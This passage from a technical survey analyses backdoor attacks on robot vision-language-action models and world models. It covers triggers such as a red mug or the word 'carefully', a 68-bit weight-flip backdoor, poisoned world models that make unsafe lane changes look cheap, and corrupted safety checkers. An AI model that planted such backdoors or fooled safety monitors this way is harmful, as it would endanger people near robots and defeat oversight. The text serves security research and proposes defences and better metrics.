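| BadVLA, red mug | The user's task fails | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| TabVLA, red dot | The arm stays still | 97.0 | 73.8 | 94.0 |
| TabVLA, word | The arm stays still | 94.5 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| TabVLA, dot and word | The arm stays still | 95.0 | 92.3 | 93.3 |
| BackdoorVLA, object and word | The arm performs the attacker's whole sequence | 75.4 | 51.6 | 48.2 |

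Figures within a row can be compared reasonably safely, and in most rows they are strikingly similar. Attacks on untampered models were far less consistent. TMA, which uses an adversarial patch, scored 100% on OpenVLA, 54.7% on SpatialVLA and 24.8% on π0-fast. RoboGCG, which adds computed text to the instruction, scored 79.1%, 6.9% and zero on the same three models. Li and colleagues attribute the differences to how the models encode actions. Backdoor attacks have an advantage here because each model learns the trigger during its own training.

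TabVLA's text trigger was the word "carefully", which users might well type on their own. This makes it more practical than BackdoorVLA's trigger, "magic", but also more likely to be activated by accident.

The scores within a column are not directly comparable because the attacks define success differently. BadVLA scores 23 to 50 percentage points higher than BackdoorVLA, but it only has to make the user's task fail. The definition given for TabVLA requires the robot to stay still, which doesn't match the attack. Its payload is an open gripper, and on the real arm the robot picked up the food and dropped it halfway. Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores on LIBERO-Goal to tasks that never require the gripper to open, which suggests that they counted gripper openings.

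### Why ASR figures don't compare

When ASR is one minus task success, a policy that succeeds 60% of the time has an ASR of 40% with no attack. *AttackVLA* reports results close to this for SpatialVLA. UADA, another adversarial patch attack, has an average ASR of 39.5% on that model. In the tests of BackdoorVLA's trigger types, backdoored copies of SpatialVLA failed 39% to 43% of tasks when no trigger was present. On LIBERO-10, UADA's ASR was 82.8%, and the backdoored copies failed 77% to 86% of tasks without a trigger.

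The patch may therefore have had no effect on SpatialVLA. If an untampered copy performs better than the backdoored ones, the patch did some harm, but the main results don't include a clean score for an untampered copy.

The same doubt applies to the test on a real arm. Li and colleagues printed the TMA patch from the simulation, placed it in the scene and measured an ASR of 42.5% over 200 trials. The arm with BackdoorVLA's backdoor failed 40% of the time with no trigger in view. If an untampered arm failed just as often, the patch added only 2.5 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

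*BadVLA*'s formula removes ordinary failures from the score by comparing the robot with an untampered one. Three hypothetical robots show the difference. Each succeeded 60% of the time before the attack, and its trigger object has no effect on an untampered robot.

| Robot after the attack | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | ASR as one minus success | ASR by *BadVLA*'s formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
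| Ignores the trigger | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Half disabled by the trigger | 60% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Broken everywhere | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The last row resembles a real experiment. As a control in *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed 68 randomly chosen bits in a robot model's weights, and the robot then failed at every task.

Even the corrected ASR misses false activations, so Zhao and colleagues add a selectivity gap:

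SG = Δ₊/S₊ − Δ₋/S₋.

S₊ is the original model's success rate with the trigger in view, and Δ₊ is how far the attack lowers it. S₋ and Δ₋ are the same quantities for scenes that contain only harmless objects, some of which resemble the trigger. On LIBERO-Spatial, the paper's own attack cut success from 97.2% to 9.9% with the trigger, a relative drop of 89.9%. With harmless objects, success fell from 97.9% to 92.7%, a relative drop of 5.3%. The selectivity gap is the difference between these relative drops, 84.6%. A backdoor that reacted to every mug would score poorly if the harmless objects included other mugs.

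Neither measure shows whether the robot did what the attacker wanted, and definitions of success differ even more between families. For BALD, success is usually a written decision; for the contextual backdoor, it is an executed payload; and for TrojanRobot, it is the movement the attacker specified. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* nevertheless charts the ASRs of representative attacks side by side, which encourages readers to rank them.

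Researchers could avoid most of the confusion by publishing success rates instead of a single derived score. Readers need the rates for both the untampered and the backdoored robot, each with and without the trigger, and the number of trials. For a targeted attack, they also need the share of triggered runs in which the robot completed the attacker's task.

### Poisoned world models

Reinforcement learning fits the four families poorly because an attacker can poison the rewards and states an agent experiences without touching a recorded demonstration. World models, which predict the result of each possible action, fit even less well. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that poisoned data can teach such a model false rules about the world. It might learn that a dangerous lane change carries little penalty, or that a grasp is safe when the object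 will slip.

A planner typically uses the world model to predict several futures, then picks the one with the best balance of reward and safety cost. Suppose changing lanes has a reward of 10 and a cost of 8, and staying in lane has a reward of 6 and a cost of 1. The net scores are 2 and 5, so the car stays in lane. If poisoning lowers the predicted cost of changing lanes to 2, that option's score rises to 8 and the car changes lanes. It may reach its destination sooner as a result. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary task scores can miss this kind of poisoning, because the agent still completes its task while breaking safety constraints.

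They divide the life of a world-model backdoor into five phases:

1. The attacker implants it through poisoned demonstrations, captions or maps.
2. It stays dormant through training and clean tests.
3. An ordinary-looking object, sign or situation activates it.
4. It appears as a false prediction, a false cost or a wrong action.
5. The robot stores the outcome as legitimate experience and may learn from it again.

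The last phase has no counterpart in a VLA whose weights stay fixed after delivery. A world model can also spread the poison to other robots. Developers use world models to generate practice scenes, so one poisoned model could produce many poisoned training examples for robot policies that never saw the original data. A developer who checked only the recordings used to train the policy, and not those used to train the world model, would miss the poison.

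World models can also serve as safety checkers. Before a robot moves, the checker predicts the next few seconds and blocks the action if the prediction includes a collision. An attacker who corrupts the checker doesn't need to change the robot's policy. Liu and colleagues call the result a predictive safety illusion, because a confident prediction makes a dangerous action look safe. They propose measuring how often a system predicts that an action is safe but the outcome is unsafe. Monitoring the predictions isn't always sufficient. They cite BadWAM, an attack on models that predict the future and choose actions together, in which the predictions can look normal while the actions are wrong.

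Much of this is extrapolation. Liu and colleagues draw on attacks on video generators, driving predictors and image classifiers, and describe direct attacks on the ranking of imagined futures as only beginning to appear. The claim about poisoned generators is inferred from work on image generation. It is plausible, but it has not yet been tested by tracing the poison from a generator into a working robot.

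### Weights changed after training

*FlipVLA* differs from the usual VLA backdoor because the attacker neither poisons data nor trains anything. Zhao and colleagues changed 68 bits in the stored weights of finished models so that a red mug would trigger failure.

The attack reuses the model's existing ability to recognise objects. Zhao and colleagues found that a few of the model's internal channels were enough to detect whether a given object was in view. They changed bits so that one channel responded strongly to the red mug and hardly at all to the background, then altered a weight in the next layer to turn that response into a large disturbance. In OpenVLA-OFT, this happens in the projector, the same small network that BadVLA retrains.

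On OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7, an NVIDIA robot model, the ASR was between 90.2% and 100% by *BadVLA*'s formula. Success fell by at most 1.5 percentage points in clean scenes and by at most 6 points in scenes with added objects other than the trigger. The backdoor was fairly specific to the red mug. The robot succeeded in at most 1.9% of runs with that mug and in at least 92% with green, blue, yellow or cyan ones. An orange mug, which is closer in colour to red, lowered success to between 65% and 83%.

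The attacker needs full knowledge of the model and a way to change chosen bits. Zhao and colleagues cite Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, as a reason to take this threat seriously. Their experiments were simulations, so they don't demonstrate such an attack on a robot's hardware. Checking the training data or supervising the training would not help, but comparing the weights in memory with a trusted copy would reveal even one changed bit.

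### What nobody has compared

No published test seems to compare prompt or pipeline attacks with attacks on VLAs. *AttackVLA* covers data collection, training and use, but only for VLAs. A fair test is possible because every attack has a physical outcome. Researchers could build the cup-and-plate robot both ways, have every attacker try to make it move the cup to the bin, and record where the cup ends up. They would still have to report the access each attack needs, because a dishonest supplier poses a very different threat from a person who donates two recordings.

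Combinations of these attacks have also had little attention. Many robots now use a language-model planner to write instructions for a VLA, so an attacker can use a weakness in one to get around a limitation in attacking the other. For example, BackdoorVLA needs an odd word that no user would type, but a compromised planner could add that word to the instructions it writes. The planner and the VLA could still each pass when tested separately. For poisoned prompts, Huang and colleagues also raise the open question of whether the poisoned examples still work after a long conversation has filled the prompt with other text.

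The widest gap is in hardware testing. Almost all the VLA results come from a simulated arm at a table, and the few physical tests use one arm and a handful of tasks. In *AttackVLA*, TabVLA scored 94% on π0-fast in simulation, with a dot drawn into the images, but only 20% on a real arm with a real cube.
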